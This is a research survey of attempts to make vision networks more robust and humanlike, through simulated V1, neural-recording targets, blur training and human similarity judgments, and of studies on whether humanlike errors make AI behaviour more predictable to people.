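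Evolution is the hardest explanation to test, because even a 3-year-old has had years of visual experience. Brain recordings from younger infants help somewhat. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* reports that researchers could tell which of 12 categories a picture belonged to from the brain activity of 130 two-month-olds. This suggests that some useful structure is present very early, though categories also differ in simple ways, such as outline and texture, that a brain could register without recognizing anything. Two-month-olds have also already had about 700 hours of visual experience, assuming 11.5 waking hours a day, which is not much less than the whole BabyView dataset.

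## Models built or trained to resemble the visual brain

Visual experience is one possible source of human robustness, and the way the brain represents images is another. Researchers can test the second possibility by giving a network one property of the visual brain and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If that property makes people robust, the altered network should also be more robust to distorted images. This test is more direct than comparing people with existing networks, which differ from people in many ways.

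### A simulated first stage

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In 2020 Dapello, Marques and colleagues observed that networks that resisted adversarial attacks better had early layers that better predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V1. They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a standard network with a simulation of V1. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, describe how it processes a picture:

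1. A bank of Gabor filters responds to stripes, each filter to one width and direction within a small area. The researchers draw the filters' settings at random from measurements of real V1 neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when the stripes are in the right position. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to the stripes wherever they fall within the area. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, with responses *a* and *b*, as √(*a*² + *b*²).
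3. The model adds random noise to every response. As in real neurons, stronger responses vary more, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average response.
4. The noisy responses pass to a standard network, which learns to classify pictures from them.

VOneNet was much more robust to adversarial attacks than the same network without the simulated V1, and it rivaled adversarial training, which takes more computation. Its gains on ordinary corruptions were small. To find out which parts of the simulated V1 helped, Baidya and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. They used ResNet-18 as the standard network and trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 categories. The table gives average accuracy for each group of corruptions. The digital group covers low contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

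| Accuracy (%) | Undistorted | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| With simulated V1 | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Simulated V1 without random noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Simulated V1 with coarse filters only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |

The random noise accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on noisy pictures, but it lowers accuracy on undistorted ones by nearly 4 points. It may have much the same effect as adding noise to the training pictures. When Baidya and colleagues added noise to half of the training pictures, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 11% in relative terms, compared with roughly 6 to 8% for the simulated V1. It also reduced accuracy on undistorted pictures by less than the simulated V1 did.

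Combining the variants worked much better. Baidya and colleagues averaged the outputs of eight networks with different versions of V1 and got 31.0% accuracy over all the corruptions, compared with 25.3% for an average of eight ordinary ResNet-18s. The different types of V1 cell evidently protect against different corruptions. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the brain is unlikely to combine them in this way.

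Some evidence suggests that the details of V1 matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a relative drop of 8.72% in robustness to corruptions when the filter settings came from a uniform distribution instead of the distribution in real neurons. But a uniform distribution may also change the balance of coarse and fine filters, and the last row of the table shows that this balance has a large effect by itself.

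Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, extended the approach to V2, the next area after V1. They trained two layers separately on small patches of photographs. They gave the second layer patches that were twice as wide and more strongly deformed, because V2 neurons respond to larger areas than V1 neurons do. An AlexNet with these two layers as its fixed first stage generalized better to out-of-distribution images than standard and adversarially trained versions, and it agreed better with people. They also added random noise and contrast changes to the patches, so augmentation may have contributed here too.

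### Copying the responses of neurons

Researchers can also train a network to represent pictures as a brain does, without knowing how the brain produces its responses. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 gray photographs to mice while recording from about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neural responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify small pictures and, at the same time, to reproduce those similarities. Training minimized

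*L* = *L*(task) + α [arctanh(*S*(network)) − arctanh(*S*(mouse))]²,

where *L*(task) is the usual penalty for classification errors, the two *S* values are the similarity of a pair of photographs in the network and in the mouse, and α sets how much the mouse data count. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale. If the similarity is 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network (invented figures), the penalty before multiplying by α is (0.20 − 0.69)², or about 0.24.

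Under the heaviest noise, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The researchers also trained two control networks, one on similarities shuffled between pairs of pictures and the other on similarities from a layer of VGG-19. Both did better than the ordinary network but worse than the mouse-trained one. Similarities taken straight from the recordings also helped less, because the recordings were too variable. The main result therefore depended on a second network, which the researchers trained to predict the neurons' responses and so filter out the variation.

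The gains against adversarial attacks were modest. Fooling the mouse-trained network typically took a 36% larger change to the image than fooling the ordinary network, but a network trained with shuffled similarities also took a 20% larger change. An adversarially trained network tolerated changes more than eight times as large as the mouse-trained network did.

The shuffled control shows that it matters which pictures the network treats as similar, but the right similarities may not have to come from a brain. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the similarities in the mouse data had a correlation of 0.83 with the pixel-by-pixel similarities of the photographs. They replaced the mouse data with a rule that set the target to 1 for pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others.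 Networks trained with this rule withstood noise and two kinds of adversarial attack about as well as the mouse-trained ones, but neither method helped against a third kind of attack. The mouse data may therefore have done little more than train the network to give nearly identical pictures nearly identical representations.

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-19 to classify gray Tiny ImageNet pictures and to predict the responses of 458 V1 neurons recorded in two macaques. Predicting each neuron's response is a looser requirement than matching similarities. The network became more robust to 9 of 14 corruptions, though it had never trained on distorted pictures. It improved on noise, blur and digital damage, but not on weather. Shuffling the responses between pictures removed the benefit.

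Safarani and colleagues also tried simulated neural data. They trained the lower layers of a network on the test distortions, then trained a new network to reproduce its responses to clean pictures. The new network became nearly as robust as the first, so responses to clean pictures can transfer robustness from one system to another. The monkey-trained network was also often close to the distortion-trained one in robustness, which is impressive because it had seen no distortions. However, the experiment had no control based on pixel similarity.

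Later visual areas have also been useful targets. In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues used recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that matching the similarities in those recordings made a recurrent network more robust to adversarial attacks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on responses from seven areas of the human visual pathway. These networks consistently resisted attacks better than networks trained on random or shuffled responses, and robustness generally increased with later areas. This pattern is harder to explain with a rule based on pixels, because later areas respond to more complex features.

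### Blur and noise as part of the visual diet

People see sharply only near the center of gaze, and objects nearer or farther than the one in focus are blurred. The photographs in ImageNet, however, are mostly sharp throughout. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that this difference in visual experience explains part of the human advantage. They trained eight CNN designs in three ways: on clear pictures only, with weak blur, or with strong blur. The weak blur was based on measurements of how out of focus the next point people look at usually is, and it left 69% of the pictures clear. The strong blur imitated the loss of detail away from the center of gaze and left a fifth clear.

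Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption. Five of the 19 were forms of blur, but strong blur training also helped with four kinds of pixel noise that weren't in the networks' training images. Like the results of Rusak and colleagues, this contradicts the 2018 conclusion that training on one distortion doesn't help with others. Strong blur training didn't help with low contrast, fog, frost or snow. In the 2021 human benchmark, it raised accuracy and agreement with people. Some of the extra agreement may reflect the smaller difference in accuracy between the networks and people.

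Strong blur also raised shape bias to over 60%, but this doesn't mean the networks learned to use an object's overall form. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mix of blurred and sharp pictures brought tolerance of blur close to the human level but improved recognition of global shape little or not at all. It also found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp pictures during training. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* reports that such a sequence did add robustness on top of five common training methods, including adversarial training. That test used only a ResNet-18 and the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

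Blur training is a form of plain augmentation, so its success doesn't show whether people became robust in the same way. *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a conference abstract by Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), bears on this question. The researchers showed twenty people in each condition heavily blurred or noisy pictures that gradually became clearer, and recorded the point at which each person identified the category. They then measured this threshold for versions of AlexNet and VGG-19 trained on different kinds of damage.

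Blur training improved tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise but only modestly with blur, and training on snow, fog and rain helped least. The strength of the training distortion seemed to matter more than its realism, because networks trained on mild noise did about as badly as those trained on weather.

The networks trained on noise had the thresholds most similar to people's. This fits poorly with the biological hypothesis, since people see blur all day but seldom see anything like heavy pixel noise. The result suggests that different training can lead to a similar tolerance, so a network's resemblance to people is weak evidence about how people acquired their tolerance.

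### Less reliance on fine detail

The interventions have similar weaknesses. The simulated V1 lowered accuracy in fog from 22.8% to 17.7%, and neither the monkey recordings nor strong blur training helped with weather. Noise mainly disrupts fine detail, while fog and low contrast also weaken the coarse differences between light and dark. A network that relied less on fine detail should therefore gain accuracy on noise but gain little, or even lose accuracy, in fog. Reduced reliance on fine detail could explain all three results without any deeper resemblance to the brain.

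Shao and colleagues tested this explanation for adversarial attacks. An attack concentrates its changes on the features a network is most sensitive to, so they measured how much of each attack consisted of fine or coarse patterns. Networks trained on later brain areas relied more on very coarse patterns and on a middle band (28 to 56 cycles across the picture) that other researchers had found critical for human recognition. Across the networks, reliance on this middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

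The researchers then trained new networks to rely on those patterns by scrambling everything else in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Training networks to rely on the middle band didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Networks trained to rely on coarse patterns were slightly more robust, even though this training changed their reliance on detail far more than the brain data had. Neither kind of training made the networks' representations much more like those in the human brain. Reliance on coarser patterns therefore seems to be a side effect of learning from the brain data rather than the main cause of the robustness. The experiment tested adversarial attacks, so this reliance may still explain robustness to noise and blur.

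### Better classifiers, worse models of neurons

If the brain's representations were the best ones for recognizing objects, improving a network's accuracy would be enough to make it more brainlike. An early comparison supported this idea, finding a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and how well they predicted the activity of neurons in monkey IT cortex, although the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks.

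Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the earlier link between accuracy and predicting brain responses had since reversed, with the more accurate networks now worse at predicting responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Transformers, self-supervised learning, adversarial training and additional training data did not remove the trade-off. The recordings covered only 28 pictures and 95 neurons, from areas that respond strongly to faces, but the same trade-off appeared in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score.

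*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that as models and datasets grew, agreement with behavior kept improving while agreement with the brain leveled off. The two studies disagree about whether prediction of IT neurons declines or levels off once recognition accuracy is high, but in both it stops improving.

Robustness doesn't guarantee similarity to the brain either. Qian and colleagues compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the later visual areas of monkeys and found them no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were. Parthasarathy and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are among the best models of the early visual areas V1 and V2, so the similarity depends on the visual area.

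Most of this work used small or older networks, such as AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, which start out far less robust than people. Jang and Tong also saw gains in three vision transformers, but they trained those on ImageNet too. None of these experiments added neural data or a simulated V1 to a model trained on billions of web images, which may have less room to improve. In the closest experiment, researchers blurred CLIP's test images without retraining it, and its errors became more humanlike.

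Linsley and colleagues found one way to avoid the trade-off. They used the neural harmonizer, which penalizes a network for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. People had marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures in an online game. Six networks trained this way predicted the responses of IT neurons significantly better than any of the other networks, though they still explained only 50 to 60% of the variation. Training on human behavior had made the networks more like a monkey's brain, even though it used no neural recordings. The experiment didn't establish whether it also made them better at recognizing distorted pictures.

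## Training on human judgments of similarity

Human judgments are much easier to collect than brain recordings, and researchers have also used them to make models more humanlike. Many researchers use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. The choice shows which two pictures the person finds most similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because they rely more on background color and texture.

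The third picture gives each comparison a context. A fox and a cat seem alike next to a starfish, but less so next to a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) explains that choices across many such contexts capture how similar two objects are in general. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. That is less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a statistical model that places every object on a map and uses their positions to predict the missing choices. Because people often disagree, even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

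A vision model turns each picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. To find the model's odd one out, researchers calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors,

*S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖),

and take the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. The share of triplets on which this matches the human choice is the model's odd-one-out accuracy. It is one measure of representational alignment, the degree to which a model's internal similarities match those that people report.

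For training, the similarities become probabilities. The probability that pictures *a* and *b* are the most similar pair is

*p* = exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (sum of exp(*S*) over all three pairs).

Suppose a model's similarities are 0.6 for fox and starfish, 0.5 for fox and cat, and 0.3 for cat and starfish (invented figures). The cat is then the model's odd one out. People judge the fox and cat to be the most similar pair, and the model assigns that pair a probability of 0.34, which training raises.

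The simplest way to do this leaves the network unchanged and learns a linear transform of its vectors, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*. The transform can make some features count more and others less, but it can't add information the vectors lack. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently more aligned with people. A transform learned from THINGS increased alignment, including on two other sets of judgments, which people made by arranging pictures.

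### Keeping the local detail

A model that matches people's similarity judgments better may be worse at other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested this with several models in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. The table shows their results for a large CLIP model. Few-shot accuracy is averaged over several tests in which a classifier learns from five examples per category. The anomaly score is the probability that the system rates a picture from an unfamiliar category as more unusual than one from the familiar category.

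| | Odd-one-out accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Naive transform | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| Global-local transform | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The naive transform is fitted only to match people's choices, and it lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. THINGS triplets usually show three unrelated objects, so people mostly choose by broad category, such as animal or furniture. A transform can match those choices without keeping different breeds of cat apart. After the naive transform, only 12.2% of ImageNet test pictures had the same nearest neighbor as before.

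The global-local transform minimizes

(1 − α) *L*(global) + α *L*(local) + λ ‖*W* − *cI*‖²,

where *L*(global) is the penalty for missing people's choices and *L*(local) is the penalty for changing which ImageNet pictures lie close together. In the last term, *I* is the identity matrix and *c* is the average of the diagonal of *W*, so this term favors transforms that merely rescale the original vectors. It seems to do most of the work of protecting local detail. With that term but no local penalty, 73.7% of pictures kept their nearest neighbor, and adding the local penalty raised this only to 76.3%.

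The gains were largest on tests of broad categories. In one test with 13 such categories, where the test pictures showed kinds of object absent from the training examples, the CLIP model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on tests of broad categories but hardly at all on the others. Training the transform on deliberately wrong choices either had no effect or greatly reduced performance, so the gains depended on what people had chosen.

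### A teacher that imitates people

Fine-tuning the whole network can change it more deeply, but 1,854 pictures are too few for this. Networks fine-tuned directly on THINGS usually became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, therefore generated more judgments with a model:

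1. They fitted a linear transform to SigLIP, a large CLIP-type model, using estimates of how divided people would be on each THINGS triplet. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
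3. They fine-tuned other models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the student models, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. The table gives the range across seven student models.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
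| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

In two rows the students score higher than people, which is possible because the benchmark is the majority answer and individual people don't always give it. The students also became less certain on triplets that took people longer. For three different categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

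The students also did better on several standard tests. One-shot accuracy, which measures learning from a single example per category, improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every student improved on all four BREEDS tests of distribution shift, in which a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

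The gains were much smaller on the kinds of images that most comparisons with humans use. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on ImageNet-C's corruptions and 1.4 points on drawings and other renditions, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. Muttenthaler and colleagues say this fits their aim of clearer concepts rather than resistance to damage. They also call the robustness gains comparable to those of methods designed for robustness, such as adversarial training. Adversarial training is easy to match on ImageNet-A, where it had lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 11.3% to 8.8% in the survey they cite.

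### How much the human judgments added

Because the researchers tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, the procedure must have caused the gains. But the students learned from a strong teacher as well as from human judgments. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never learned from human choices, and most of the one-shot improvement remained. The human-aligned teacher added a further gain, small but consistent across models and datasets (*p* < 0.01).

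The human judgments may matter more for distribution shift. Fine-tuning the teacher model on its own generated judgments improved its performance on BREEDS, and some students outperformed it on one of the four tests. However, BREEDS measures almost exactly the skill that the judgments are used to train, grouping objects into broad categories. A network trained only on the generated judgments matched the other students on two BREEDS tests but reached only 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

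*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of these aligned models with their originals. The aligned models averaged 57.9% odd-one-out accuracy, up from 48.0%, and better predicted activity in the visual cortex. But a high score after fitting is weak evidence about the original model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that fitting a linear transform to THINGS choices moves very different models toward the same arrangement of objects.

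### Training on the parts that people mark

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the neural harmonizer, which Linsley and colleagues later used to make networks better models of neurons. Most of the paper's data came from an online game in which a network tried to name an object from the parts that the player marked.

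They first compared the players' maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each of 84 networks' answers. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between groups of people, the most humanlike network, DenseNet-121, scored 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet-121 were generally less humanlike. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but scored only 22% on this scale. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single average map that mostly marked the center of the picture.

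The harmonizer's penalty compares the players' maps with the network's at several levels of blur, and only in the most important areas. Training with this penalty made four networks more accurate on ImageNet and brought their maps closer to the players'. The networks also agreed better with maps from a separate game between two people, which were not used in training. Among existing networks, higher accuracy went with lower alignment, but training that raised alignment also raised accuracy. The correlation across models therefore did not predict the effect of training.

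### Comparing existing models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that both very high and very low alignment would help a model learn from few examples. They imagine a teacher describing a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cat than to a truck?" If the two have different maps of similarity, a share ε of the answers will be wrong on the student's map. The useful information per answer, in bits, is

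*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/*C*. With perfect alignment, *C* is 1. If 10% of answers are wrong, *C* is 0.53 and the student needs nearly twice as many. At 50% the answers carry no information. At 90% *C* is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. Plotted against alignment, few-shot performance should therefore form a U.

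They tested this on 491 models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people, and found a U for few-shot learning. Accuracy on unusual images followed a similar pattern:

| Five models with | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest alignment | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Average alignment | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest alignment | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

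These apparently large differences are between averages of only five models each, and the models also differ in size and training. Across all 491 models, after correction for ImageNet accuracy, the squared distance from average alignment correlated only 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on these sets, which explains at most 6% of the variation. For one-shot learning, alignment explained about 20%.

The theory also doesn't really explain the left side of the U. It predicts that a model will perform well if it disagrees with people more often than chance, but the test measured distance from the average model. The least aligned network in the AligNet study matched people on 34.8% of THINGS triplets, slightly above chance, so the theory implies it should learn badly. The left side may partly reflect particular model families. For example, all the BEiT transformers had very low alignment and high few-shot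 performance.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether more humanlike models are more secure. The researchers attacked 118 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four adversarial attacks, and compared the results with the models' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behavior explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with robustness under stronger ones. Many individual behavioral benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness.

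A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure sensitivity to texture or preference for shape. With 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths, some strong correlations would appear by chance, but those would be unlikely to share a theme. Adversarial training may explain why texture and shape benchmarks predict robustness, since it raises both shape bias and resistance to attack. Hoak and colleagues left out seven models with a simulated V1 because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated those models' robustness.

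Studies disagree partly because they measure "alignment" in different ways. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared measures across 42 models and found that similar measures tended to agree, except for odd-one-out similarity. Robustness can therefore be weakly linked to average Brain-Score results and still improve with odd-one-out training. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) measured alignment using people's ratings of distorted pictures and found that stronger data augmentation reduced it. Augmentation is also one of the more reliable ways to improve robustness, so robustness can rise while alignment on this measure falls.

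Robust models don't necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained classifiers categorized differently. One classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers matched 48.6 to 51.3% of people's choices on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, while the majority answer of other people matched 85.0 to 86.8%.

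The average of about 50% was inevitable, and therefore uninformative, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with whichever category a person chose. However, people mostly agreed with one another, and none of the four classifiers matched them clearly better than the rest. A fairer test comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were designed to make robust classifiers disagree.

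## Whether humanlike generalization makes AI behavior more predictable

Some researchers want humanlike models for safety as well as for science. Their case rests on predictability and runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to decide when to rely on a system in situations that nobody has tested.
2. They decide by expecting it to fail where a person would.
3. A system with different errors breaks that expectation, so people rely on it in the wrong places.
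4. Safe reliance therefore requires systems that generalize as people do.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, note that most uses of a language model have no benchmark, so users generalize from the few answers they have seen. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for people's tendency to judge AI by which tasks humans find easy or hard. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researcher José Hernández Orallo names the mismatch between models' performance and people's sense of difficulty as a main concern about reliability.

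*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) argues that humanlike representations improve trust because people can better understand what a system learns. It also found that agents with more humanlike representations took fewer unsafe actions. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the milder claim that it matters to align a system's representations as well as its values.

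### What people expect of a model

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the second step with 414 school math problems. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, then gave the same problems to ChatGPT (version 3.5). ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT's success did not correlate with the problems' difficulty for people. Other participants then predicted, for money, whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. For every 10 percentage points of added difficulty, they lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the correct adjustment for ChatGPT was zero.

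In a second experiment, participants divided problems between people and an AI system. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, giving the AI every problem solves 66% of them, and giving it only the hard ones solves 72%. After 60 practice rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each. The result matters for the fourth step because expectations became more accurate without any change in the AI's errors.

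Strange errors can also make people rely on a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were highly useful. They showed parents some of its wrong answers, which were all equally useless but differed in how far they were from what a sensible person would say. Of the parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

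The second step therefore has good support, at least for math and text. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Whether different errors mislead people

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the third step with two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, it will be wrong a third of the time. The weaker model is never wrong, because users trust it only with arithmetic.

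To find out how people really generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 cases in which a person estimated a language model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and revised the estimate. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these revisions, and used its estimates of human belief to score eight models. Each answer's score was

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

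where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with that weight relies on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569) for users who require 50% confidence, but lowest (0.379) for users who require 99%. They concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

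The second result is weaker than it sounds. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. People gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and gave Alpaca, a much weaker model with the best score, about 61%. This one-point difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 also presumably got more of the first questions right, which would raise people's expectations regardless of how humanlike its errors were.

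A better test compares predictions about a machine with predictions about a person. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) did this with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, 119 students watched the first part of landings by a neural network and by a person, and guessed whether each would succeed. The experimenters had adjusted the game so that the network did about as well as people, but the network flew differently, often coming down outside the flags and sliding across the ground.

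The students correctly predicted 66% of the person's failures but only 54% of the network's, barely better than guessing. The gap remained when they didn't know whether the person or the network was flying, so it came from the flying itself and not from beliefs about AI. The students thought they had predicted both equally well. This is good evidence for the third step, although the students got no feedback on their guesses, which might have helped them learn how the network tends to fail.

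### Guessing a network's wrong answers

For images, the main dispute concerns pictures designed to fool networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 1,800 people online such pictures, including a golden blob that a network classified as a bagel, colored static, altered handwritten digits and objects with a misleading texture. In most of the eight experiments, people had to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. When choosing between two labels, they picked the network's 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images.

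Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% figure is a poor measure of how often people agreed with the network, because a participant who matched it on only 2 of 48 pictures counted as better than chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. Average agreement was 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

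In one set of experiments, how often people agreed with a neural network's label for an image depended heavily on the other labels offered. For example, the network called a picture with an orange curve a volcano, and participants could choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. When all four labels suited the picture, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the alternatives were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. On images resembling television static, generated for the experiments, people did no better than chance.

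Both sets of results can be right, because some fooling pictures resemble their labels enough for people to beat chance but not enough for them to anticipate a network in practice. In the original study, Zhou and Firestone also asked a separate group simply what the pictures showed. Agreement with the network was 10.0% in that group, compared with 10.1% among people trying to predict it. The people making predictions apparently had no separate idea of how a network classifies pictures and relied on their own impressions, which fits the second step.

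Participants in the experiment with static improved over its eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that training could help people anticipate networks. However, all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could also have improved by ruling out those they had already chosen.

None of this quite tests reliance. The participants knew that the network had given a surprising answer and had to guess which one, whereas a driver needs to know whether the next answer will be wrong. The 2025 study *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* comes closer to real use. Participants watched image sequences in which highlighting showed where a detector had found people, and judged how well it had done. But they were evaluating errors they could already see, not predicting new ones. For vision models, the evidence for the third step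 still comes mostly from games and text.

### The value of different errors

Different errors make a second opinion useful, although the argument treats them as a problem. The table shows three cases in which a person and a model each name 80% of pictures correctly: independent errors, identical errors, and a kappa of 0.4, which is close to the kappa between two people on the 2021 benchmark.

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
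|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (kappa 0) | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| Partly shared (kappa 0.4) | 70.4% | 19.2% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Identical (kappa 1) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

(The last column assumes that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.)

If a person and a model each classify 80% of images correctly and make identical errors, the model adds nothing because the two never disagree. If their errors are independent, disagreement reveals four-fifths of the model's mistakes. Always picking the right answer when they disagree would then raise accuracy to 96%, but picking between them at random would leave it at 80%.

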